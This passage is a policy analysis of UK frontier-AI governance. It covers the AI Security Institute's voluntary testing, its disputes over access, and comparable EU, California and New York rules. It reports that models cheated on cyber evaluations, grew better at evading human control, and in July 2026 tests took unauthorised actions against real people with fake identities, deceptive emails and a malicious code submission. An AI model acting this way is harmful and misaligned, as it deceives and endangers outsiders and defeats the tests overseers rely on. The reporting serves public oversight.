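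Their allies in the House of Lords repeatedly tried to add protections for copyright owners to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was already going through Parliament. One proposal, amendment 49F, would have made AI developers disclose their use of copyrighted material, according to Centre Think Tank's *AI leadership requires legislation* (2025). The government resisted, and because both Houses must agree on the same text before a bill can become law, the bill went back and forth between them.

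Kyle softened his tone on 22 May, telling MPs that he regretted naming a preferred option because some people thought he had taken sides before listening to them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025). The bill became law on 19 June with very little about AI and copyright. It instead gave ministers nine months to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on subjects such as licensing, transparency and enforcement, Osborne Clarke explained. The law firm Pinsent Masons predicted in *AI and copyright* that the timetable would increase the pressure to legislate.

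The dispute also changed the plan for frontier AI. By 9 June Kyle had dropped the short bill in favour of a "comprehensive" one covering both safety and copyright in the next parliamentary session, according to TechMarketView's *UK government delays AI regulation* (2025). The change could delay legislation until May 2026. The year before, he had assured technology firms that he would not let the legislation become a "Christmas tree bill".

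Any AI bill would have given peers another chance to add copyright amendments, so ministers may have preferred to settle both matters at once. The short bill, however, would mainly have made a few companies' existing promises binding, while copyright set those companies against a large and well-organised creative sector. Once ministers combined the two, compulsory testing had to wait for a compromise on a subject unrelated to dangerous capabilities.

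Copyright explains this second postponement much better than the first, because the bill had already slipped to the summer by the time the fight between the two Houses peaked in May and June. If a wish to please Washington played a part, it probably mattered more early in the year.

### A new minister and no timetable

When Kyle announced the wider bill, the next session was nearly a year away and the consultation had not begun. The Conservative peer Lord Holmes asked on 21 July when it would appear (Parallel Parliament, 2025). That month Lewis Silkin (2025) advised readers not to expect British AI legislation "any time soon".

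In September Starmer reshuffled his cabinet, making Liz Kendall Technology Secretary and moving Kyle to the business department. PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high* (2025), an opinion piece published within days of her appointment, said Kendall had a "unique opportunity" to deliver the promised bill. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy* pointed out that she inherited neither a bill nor a published consultation. Kyle had left office without a draft law even though, as the same article recalled, he had warned in Munich that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic".

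Under Kendall, the government stopped naming a date. A minister told the Lords on 17 November that the government did not speculate about legislation in future sessions and that she could not confirm the timing of any bill, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). Narayan gave the same response in January 2026 to an MP who asked about progress, in a written answer published by UK Parliament.

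Ministers often answer this way before a King's Speech, so little can be inferred about their intentions from the words alone. But Kyle had publicly promised a bill for the next session only months earlier, and his successors would not repeat the promise. The session opened in May 2026 without one, and IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* called the absence conspicuous. Ministers did go on to consider a safety law during 2026.

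### The Tech Prosperity Deal

Soon after Kendall's appointment, Trump came to Britain on a state visit. On 18 September 2025 the two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal at Chequers, the Prime Minister's country house. The full text, in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. The governments planned to set up joint research programmes and promote each other's AI exports. They also intended to advance "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks", a phrase they did not define.

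Under the deal, the Institute would work more closely with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, on how to measure AI models and understand the most advanced capabilities, and the two bodies would exchange staff. This was useful to Britain because the country was testing American models.

The deal is not legally binding and commits neither country to spend anything. Either government can withdraw by giving notice. Britain could therefore pass a law on frontier AI without breaking the deal. But the deal would take effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a wider trade agreement, so the United States could withhold cooperation on technology to win concessions on other subjects.

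It did so within three months. In December American officials stalled the deal over British digital regulation and food standards, according to Reuters' *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain* (2025). The Chancellor had recently confirmed that Britain would keep its digital services tax, a 2% levy on the British revenues of large search engines, social media companies and online marketplaces. The tax raises about £800 million a year, mostly from American firms. In City AM's *US puts UK tech deal on ice after Budget digital tax move*, a British official called the move "hardball negotiating" and said London would stand its ground.

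Talks restarted in February 2026, but the two sides could not agree on the tax or on Britain's online safety rules, Kirkwood writes. Kyle, by then Business Secretary, still presented the deal as a success. In June he told a conference in Brussels that it had led to £300 billion of transatlantic commercial activity, and suggested a similar partnership with the EU, according to Martuscelli (2026), in *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*. His figure is almost ten times the £31 billion of investment that technology companies announced alongside the deal, so it must include much more than that investment. Some of the companies' investment pledges have since fallen through.

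In August, after Trump threatened 100% tariffs on countries with digital taxes, Britain signalled that it might reconsider its digital services tax (Ventura, 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*). By then Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer as Prime Minister. Before taking office, he had suggested that he would enforce technology regulation more firmly. At the end of October, negotiators had only partly revived the deal, and Kirkwood asked whether Burnham would give up powers over technology companies to complete it.

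The deal came months after the bill's first two postponements, so it cannot have caused them. The published accounts of the talks also include no American demand that Britain abandon a law on frontier AI. The disputes were about tax, online safety and food. But ministers saw the United States suspend an agreement they valued, partly over British laws that already applied to American technology firms. A law making those firms hand over their newest models would risk a similar reaction.

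### The AI Growth Lab

While the safety bill was delayed, Kendall's department started work on a different kind of AI law. On 21 October 2025 it asked for evidence on an AI Growth Lab (DSIT, *AI Growth Lab*, 2025). The Lab would be an economy-wide sandbox, a scheme in which companies try out new products under relaxed rules while officials watch closely. It would oversee products that existing regulation holds back.

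Suppose a company has software that can write reports on routine hospital scans, but a rule drafted before such software existed requires a doctor to write them. The Lab could change the rule for that company for a limited period in selected hospitals. Officials could end the trial if the software missed tumours, before other hospitals adopted it. If patients came to no harm, ministers would have evidence for changing the rule permanently. Baroness Lloyd told Parliament that the changes would be "time-limited" and "closely supervised".

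The idea resembles one of Clifford's more radical suggestions, which was that if regulators proved too cautious, a central body more willing to take risks might license AI products in place of the normal sector rules and take on the legal liability. A body able to override sector regulators would create the kind of conflict that ministers had feared from a central AI regulator in 2023, although its purpose would be to loosen the rules.

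The department accepted evidence until 7 January 2026 and proposed that the Lab operate across the United Kingdom in areas of regulation reserved to the Westminster Parliament. In May the government announced a Regulating for Growth Bill to create the necessary sandbox powers, RPC reports. The new session would therefore include legislation to help companies deploy AI, but the bill would do little about the dangers of frontier models, because a sandbox can only relax existing rules and Britain has none on those dangers.

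## How the Institute tests models, and what it cannot compel

The Institute never received the statutory footing that Kyle had promised, but it still grew. It says it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, many of them from AI companies, universities and non-profit laboratories. It also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing capacity.

### Staff and place in government

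The Institute has also recruited from British intelligence agencies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Hogarth is still the chair. Adam Beaumont was the director in 2025, and Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell now share the post. Both signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) in November.

The Institute remains part of central government. Its website still lists the abolished DSIT as its parent department. The minister for AI now works across the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The Cabinet Office answered press questions about the Institute in September.

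No Act sets out the Institute's duties, so Parliament has few ways to examine its work. In July 2026 the Business Committee asked to meet the Institute's staff for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. In a letter to de Zoete of 7 September, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months and that the Institute had then offered a date when MPs were away. This may have been only poor scheduling, but Byrne wrote that public institutions were not expected to treat Parliament this way.

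Besides testing models, the Institute publishes its testing software, Inspect, for free, and several other national institutes use it. It also leads a coalition that has raised £27 million for research on keeping AI systems under control, and it briefs regulators. A government witness told a UK parliamentary committee that the Institute often speaks to Ofcom.

### How a developer grants access

The Institute needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased model. Narayan told MPs in October 2025 that the Institute examined models before and after release and had tested more than 30 since November 2023, according to UK Parliament.

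Some companies have agreed to cooperate extensively. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, versions unavailable to customers and internal security information (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 3 before its release and signed a wider research agreement in December 2025. Microsoft agreed in May 2026 to work with the Institute on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards (AI Security Institute, *Updates on AISI's work*).

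The public can't easily find out which companies have refused the Institute access to their models. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the Institute the same early access to their latest models as Google DeepMind. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested", according to UK Parliament. To the public, a company that refuses therefore looks much like one whose results are confidential. This makes refusing less embarrassing, which might make companies less likely to cooperate.

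### From the first run to the result

The Institute's staff usually test both what a model can do and how well its safeguards prevent misuse, and these tests require different versions of the model. A model that refuses to help with a cyber-attack may still be able to carry one out, so for capability tests the developer often switches off the relevant safeguards. For safeguard tests the developer leaves them on, and the staff try to get past them. Anthropic has also let testers work with early versions of its safeguards and with data from its classifiers, the separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests.

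The capability tests concentrate on a few subjects:

- Cyber: whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, from short puzzles to long simulated attacks.
- Chemistry and biology: how its knowledge compares with that of human experts, and whether it could help someone misuse it.
- Autonomy: whether it could copy itself to other computers, for example, or would sabotage safety research that people had asked it to do.

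A computer marks the simplest tests, which are sets of questions. For longer tasks, Institute staff let the model work as an agent, run the task several times and count how often it succeeds. They also estimate how long an expert would need for each task. A model's time horizon at 80% reliability is the length of task, measured in expert time, that it completes four times out of five. The Institute calls this an inexact predictor of which tasks a model can complete, because models struggle with some tasks that people find quick and easily complete others that people find hard.

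A low score does not prove that a model is safe. Models often do better when they can process more text, so a test that tightly limits the amount of text can make a capable model look weak. According to Hersey, the Institute has warned that cheap evaluations could distort decisions about whether to release a model. A high score can also mislead, because the model may have cheated. In July 2026 the Institute said it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. This is one reason its staff also study transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did.

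The Institute shares its results with the company, whose engineers "try to fix it, report something back to us", a computer scientist at the Institute told The Star, which also reported that staff had found major safety gaps in every leading model they had tested. The results are more useful before a launch, when a company can change its safeguards much more easily. Ministers and other parts of government can also use the findings. The Institute publishes some of them, often after the model has gone on sale.

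A developer that disagrees with a finding can release the model anyway. The Institute can repeat the test, argue its case, tell ministers or publish the finding, but it can't impose its view. Developers can also check its work. After the Institute reported that an Anthropic model had misbehaved in July 2026, the company began its own review of the transcripts, which was still unfinished in September.

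### The Zero Energy test

The Institute's most striking result so far came from a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. In the Institute's earlier ranges, experts had arranged vulnerabilities into a chain, so there was always a route to the target. By May 2026, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed both ranges then in use, so the staff needed a harder test.

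The AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) spent five months building Zero Energy, a cyber range that imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The designers worked out how an attacker might approach the network, reviewed its security and did not deliberately leave a way in (AI Security Institute, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026; Faisal, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*, 2026). A model had to find a weakness the designers had missed and exploit it without human help.

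The Institute tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards off and announced the results on 1 December.

| Model | Result on Zero Energy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every run |
| GPT-6 Astra | Completed 11 runs; a technical fault in the test equipment stopped the 12th |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Completed all 12 runs |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The Institute had expected the range to last for some time, but the models solved it on the first attempt.

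The model succeeded in all 12 runs, but it might sometimes fail in further runs. A model that succeeded only 78% of the time would complete 12 runs in a row about once in every 20 such experiments. The difference from GPT-5.6 Sol, however, is far too large to be luck. At $50 a run, an attacker could easily afford several failures.

It is harder to say how the model would do against a real company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching the network and that a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. An alert defender might have noticed the intrusion and shut it down. The version customers use also has its safeguards on, so the result does not show that an ordinary user could repeat the attack.

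It does show how much depends on those safeguards and on OpenAI keeping the model secure. A thief who obtained the trained parameters could try to remove the safeguards. Geoffrey Irving, the Institute's former chief scientist, told *The Guardian* that AI companies could not prevent a hostile state from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

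The NCSC responded by urging organisations to reassess their resilience immediately, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The advice was sensible but aimed at possible victims, and neither the NCSC nor the Institute could require OpenAI to change anything.

### What two years of testing found

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, was its first public analysis of its test results over time. The models had improved in every area the Institute tested. In parts of chemistry and biology they were well ahead of experts with PhDs, and their cyber skills had advanced rapidly for both attack and defence, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). They had also become better able to evade human control.

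Safeguards had also improved. The testers could still find a jailbreak, a technique for overriding the safeguards, in every model, but finding one took 40 times as long as it had two years earlier. This is progress against casual misuse, but it offers less protection against a determined group, which needs only one working method and may have plenty of time to look for it.

The Institute's estimates of cyber progress soon looked too low. In November 2025 it estimated that the models' time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The revision raised the implied growth over a year from almost threefold to almost sixfold. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then significantly exceeded even the faster trend. The Institute could not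 tell whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a still faster trend.

Open-weight models were also catching up with closed ones. For most of 2025, the best of them matched the cyber skills of closed models released six to ten months earlier. In mid-2026 the Institute found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were only four to seven months behind. It cautioned that open-weight developers might not be able to reproduce the latest jumps.

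If the gap between closed and open models holds, a worrying result in a closed model gives the government perhaps half a year's warning before anyone can download a similar one. This is a good reason to test closed models early. It also means that persuading one company to add safeguards helps only for a limited time.

### A test that reached real people

The Institute's own work can be dangerous. Between 25 and 28 July 2026 it ran 122 cyber tests with some safeguards off and access to the open internet. In ten of them, the models took 19 unauthorised actions targeting real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The models invented false identities and sent deceptive emails. One tried to get malicious code into a real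 software project, but a human reviewer rejected it, and investigators found no actual harm.

The Institute disclosed what had happened on 4 August in its *Incident Report*. It helped GitHub, the software-sharing site involved, clean up and contact the users the models had approached. It later tightened the security of its tests. Anthropic accepted that failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour had contributed, and paused some of its external cyber evaluations.

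The case is a warning for any plan to expand government testing, because the Institute's containment in July was not good enough. A body that runs the most capable models without their usual safeguards needs containment at least as good as the developers'.

### What the Institute cannot demand

In July the Institute and its American counterpart assessed China's Kimi K3, an open-weight model. The most capable models are closed, however, and the Institute has no right to access them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that giving it that right would take legislation.

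The Institute also has no right to inspect a company's internal systems. A developer may use a new model in its own research for months before offering it to customers, and a test shortly before release comes too late to deal with anything that goes wrong in that period. Some companies have invited the Institute to examine the systems they use to supervise models internally, but they could withdraw that access at any time.

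No British law requires a developer to tell the Institute when one of its models causes or nearly causes serious harm. The Institute's staff knew about the July incident because it happened in their own tests. On the day they published their account, OpenAI chose to disclose a separate case found by Irregular, a private testing company, and that is how the case became known in Britain.

The Institute also cannot delay a release. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, called in July for a regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The group praised the AI Security Institute's technical ability but said its work was disconnected from regulatory action, so Britain could identify a risk but not be able to prevent it.

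### Losing and regaining access in autumn 2026

In 2026 the British government, which had mostly worried about whether companies would cooperate, discovered that Washington could stop them from doing so. On 12 June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI models* that by July the Trump administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Institute was still able to test Mythos 5 that month.

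The *Financial Times* reported in early September that Anthropic had not let the Institute test the next version, Mythos 5.1, before its release, which caused concern in Whitehall. Only selected American organisations could use the model. The Cabinet Office said that the Institute was continuing to work closely with Anthropic, but did not say whether the Institute would receive Mythos 5.1 later.

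On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later *Politico* reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the Institute until American agencies had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg.

The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official said it was meant to ensure that US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official added that these were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

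The security argument for this policy is reasonable. A model that can find unknown weaknesses in software can find them in American government systems, and the US would want to fix those before more people had the model. But the Institute had tested Mythos Preview before its deployment in the spring, so either American agencies had gone first then too, or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

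British ministers and officials negotiated over the following weeks, raising the matter at the United Nations in New York and at a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. On 11 October *The Telegraph* reported that the White House had reversed its position after lobbying by Narayan. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported that American developers could again share unreleased models with Britain without coming into conflict with the administration.

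Narayan (2026) confirmed the outcome the next day in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament. He said the government had been working with the laboratories and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before their release, and that the Institute's scientists were now evaluating the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

"Retain" implies continuous access, but access had been interrupted. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the first report of the White House request and the restoration of access. The interruption for Mythos 5.1 had lasted at least a month. Narayan also named only a Google model, whereas the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. He gave no terms, and nothing in the statement would prevent another American request when the next model is ready.

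The Institute has tested OpenAI's models since then. The Zero Energy results cover GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off, a version an outside tester could hardly get without OpenAI's help. So the negotiations, or the American change of mind, seem to have produced real access. But Britain regained that access through diplomacy, and would have had no legal claim to it if diplomacy had failed.

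### Does goodwill make the Institute soft?

A tester that needs a company's permission has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Even without threats, staff might soften a finding or keep it private because they want access to the next model. Companies can also use other testers. Google DeepMind (2025) lists Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside experts who test its models, so it could still advertise independent testing if it fell out with the British government.

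The Institute's published work does not seem lenient towards AI companies. Its account of the July incident named Anthropic and OpenAI and gave the number of actions by each company's model. On 28 September, four days after the news of the White House request, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The Institute would probably have delayed that report if it were desperate to please OpenAI.

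Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 only weeks after the Institute had embarrassed it with a critical report on Mythos 5. The American policy is a better explanation than retaliation, because the policy also applied to OpenAI. Still, the timing might lead the Institute's staff to suspect retaliation.

The Institute does not publish all of its work. The government won't say which models the Institute has tested, so outsiders can't check whether it withholds its most awkward findings. A public list of the models the Institute has asked for and received would help them check, and would not need to include dangerous technical detail.

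The Institute's defenders argue that goodwill has brought it things no regulator has. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, tomsmilton writes that the Institute was the only government body outside the US to receive Mythos for safety testing. It has also attracted people who could earn more elsewhere, such as the computer scientist in The Star, who had turned down the chance of a technology job in San Francisco.

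This defence is strongest on the practical side of testing. A law could make a company hand over a model, but it would be harder to make the company's engineers prepare a special version, explain how the model's safeguards work and spend a week fixing what the testers find. If the relationship turned hostile, lawyers might advise the company to supply only what the law required.

But cooperation can continue alongside a legal power. Banks share a good deal with the FCA informally, partly because both sides know that it could require them to. Talented people may well join the Institute because the work is interesting and important, and a legal right to see the models would hardly change that. The case for goodwill is therefore a much stronger reason to draft a law carefully than to have no law.

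The autumn dispute also showed how little a British law might achieve on its own. Parliament could forbid a company to sell an untested model in Britain, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 to British customers. If the US government told an American company to keep a model in the United States, the company would probably obey, whatever British law required. A statutory power would give the Institute more leverage over companies that want British customers, but it would help much less in a dispute with the US government.

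Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the Institute should become less dependent on early access. For example, it could help British testing companies become trusted suppliers, or it could develop ways to verify AI developers' claims about their systems. This would give it useful work to do if access were interrupted again. It would not replace pre-release testing, because ministers cannot use other research to find out what an unseen model can do.

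## What EU and US rules require of frontier developers

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a frontier model and fine a developer that refuses, which the Institute cannot do. California has required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents since January 2026, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. The US federal government has no comparable law and works through agreements with the companies, although it also has stronger ways to put pressure on them.

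### The AI Act's rules for advanced models

Much of the EU's AI Act regulates particular uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, however customers use them, and its duties took effect on 2 August 2025. For models already on the market by then, companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which sets out the Act as amended in July.

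Every developer of a general-purpose model must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of what it trained the model on. Most must also keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build products on the model. Stricter duties apply to models with what the Act calls systemic risk, EU law's closest equivalent to frontier AI. The Act presumes a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers.

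A threshold based on computing power partly answers Sunak's objection to legislating for a poorly understood technology. A company can work out before training begins whether a model will exceed it, and nobody has to agree first on how to measure danger. But a company with more efficient methods might build a dangerous model with less computing power. To allow for this, the Act lets the Commission add a model below the threshold to the category, for example after a warning from its scientific panel. A developer can also argue that one above it does not belong there. The Commission must revise the threshold when the technology makes that necessary.

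A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. For a planned training run, the two weeks can therefore start before the training does. The developer must then:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale and use;
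- report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay";
- protect the model, and the hardware it runs on, against cyber-attacks.

These duties are broad, and a Code of Practice supplies the detail. Signing it is optional, but a developer that does not sign must show the European Commission that it complies by other adequate means. The Commission reports that most of the relevant companies have signed. In the summer of 2025 they included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign but is still bound by the Act. In the UK, by contrast, a developer that turns down the Institute has no other duty to let the government examine its model.

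### What the AI Office can demand

For the first year, the Commission was largely limited to receiving information from developers and holding what it calls technical compliance dialogues. It gained the power to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines in August 2026, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, through the AI Office, so a developer does not face 27 national regulators over the same model.

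The Commission would normally start an investigation by asking the company for documents, setting a deadline and stating the fine for a false or incomplete answer. If the documents don't show whether the company has complied, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model after consulting a board of member states. It may ask for access through an API, the connection that lets other software use a model, or through other technical means, including source code. It can bring in independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

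If an evaluation raises serious and well-founded concern, the Commission can ask the company to reduce the risk. It can also ask the company to restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. The Act calls these "requests", but a company that ignores one can be fined. The Commission can instead accept a company's own proposals for reducing a risk and make them binding.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The percentage is higher once turnover passes €500 million, so it sets the maximum for all the leading developers. The Commission must show that the company acted deliberately or negligently, and must hear its side before imposing a fine. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

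These powers are substantial, but they are not a licensing system, because a developer does not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model. A recall would also do very little about copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

The AI Office may also be short of people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate for its coming enforcement work. The think tank recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office's power to demand access to a model is of little use if it has too few people able to test it. Britain may be better placed than the EU on this point, because the Institute already has more than 100 technical staff.

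### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

In July 2026, just before these powers took effect, the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law postponed the duties for high-risk AI, meaning AI in sensitive uses or in products that already have EU safety rules. The deadline moved by 16 months for sensitive uses, to 2 December 2027, and by 12 months for regulated products, to 2 August 2028. Headlines about the delay made the law look like a general retreat.

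The Omnibus did little to help frontier developers. Their duties had already applied for a year, and the Omnibus rolled back nothing already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide from an independent information service. The amended text keeps the threshold of 10^25 operations, the duty to report incidents and the maximum fines. While the proposal was still being negotiated, Lawfare pointed out that the delay would not affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

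The Omnibus gave the AI Office more to do, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes. The office now has sole responsibility for AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company makes both, according to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. ChatGPT is an example, since OpenAI makes both the chatbot and the models behind it. So the delay is better evidence of EU doubts about the rules for everyday uses of AI, which Britain leaves to existing regulators, than of the EU giving up on regulating frontier AI.

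### California's SB 53

California enacted the first American law aimed at frontier models on 29 September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure, and counts any computing used to modify the model later. Most of its duties apply to large frontier developers, companies that train such models and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

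A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework. In it, the company explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what protections it applies and how it stops people stealing unreleased models. It must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with its reasons within 30 days. When it releases a model, it must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and describes how far outside evaluators took part.

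The law also covers a company's use of a model in its own research before customers see it. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The Institute would find such a summary useful.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyber-attack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

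Developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include loss of control of a model or theft of a model that leads to injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, even if no one is injured, when the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

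In July 2026, models that the Institute was testing deceived real people. Anthropic and OpenAI would probably have had no duty to report the accident in California, because nobody was hurt, the victims were outsiders and it happened during a test. Yet a regulator could learn from this kind of near miss.

California's SB 53 closely resembles the law that Kyle promised Britain in 2024. It legally requires companies to write the frameworks they had already agreed to write, and the state's Attorney General can sue a company that breaks its own framework. The Attorney General cannot sue a company for making vague promises, a weakness that a British version might have shared. However, SB 53 makes evasion riskier by banning materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protecting safety staff who report dangers.

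Only the Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for companies of this size. Developers with revenue of $500 million or less must still report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but they are exempt from the civil penalty. A new company with billions of dollars from investors but few customers could therefore train a very powerful model without risking this penalty. The law gives California no right to examine a model or delay its release.

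Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, adding to the state's rules, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). The law sets up organisations that can assess AI models, and requires them to have the right expertise and to stay independent of the companies they assess. A second new law creates a state register of AI auditors, CIO Dive reported. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, describes the SB 813 framework as voluntary, so companies can get an outside assessment but don't have to.

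### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally differed from California's law but now largely follows it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 but warned that it was too vague, and on 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought in California's definitions, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Both laws use thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to models developed, deployed or operating in the state.

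New York's law is stricter than California's SB 53 in several ways. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of establishing, or having good reason to believe, that one has happened. It reports to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can write further rules, a general power that California did not give its agency. A large developer also needs the New York office's agreement to report on internal risks less often than every three months.

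Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement names the company, its main owners and people officials can contact, and the company must renew it every two years. Large developers also share the cost of running the office. Filing is only a little like getting a licence, because the statement does not cover the model's safety and the penalty for not filing is low, at $1,000 a day plus any unpaid share of the costs.

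New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* caps fines for more serious breaches, such as failing to report an incident, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. DWT overstates these fines when it describes them as "starting at $1 million".

### Washington's challenge to the states

The federal government could still block both state laws. Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". His administration has also proposed that federal law override state laws, including those on AI development. DWT thought in April that SB 53 and the RAISE Act could be prime targets.

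A presidential order cannot repeal a state law. That would take an Act of Congress or a successful court case, and until then companies have to comply. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract. If the federal government adopts an equivalent reporting rule, both states allow their agencies to accept reports made under it.

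The federal government tests models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and took its present name in June 2025. Like its British counterpart, it works by agreement and has no statutory power to demand a model. The two bodies planned to exchange staff under the Technology Prosperity Deal.

A voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models followed a presidential order of 2 June 2026 and gives the government priority access. Very little is known about its terms because the administration has kept it confidential. In a letter to Trump on 9 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked him to publish the framework, arguing that it "must be public" and that officials should develop it openly (ARI, 2026).

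American developers have more reason to cooperate with a voluntary scheme in the United States than in Britain. A company that needs the US government's permission to serve its foreign customers, as Anthropic did in June, will be reluctant to refuse an official request. The interruption to the Institute's access in September suggests that the White House can get developers to comply without an AI law.

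### The White House Accord

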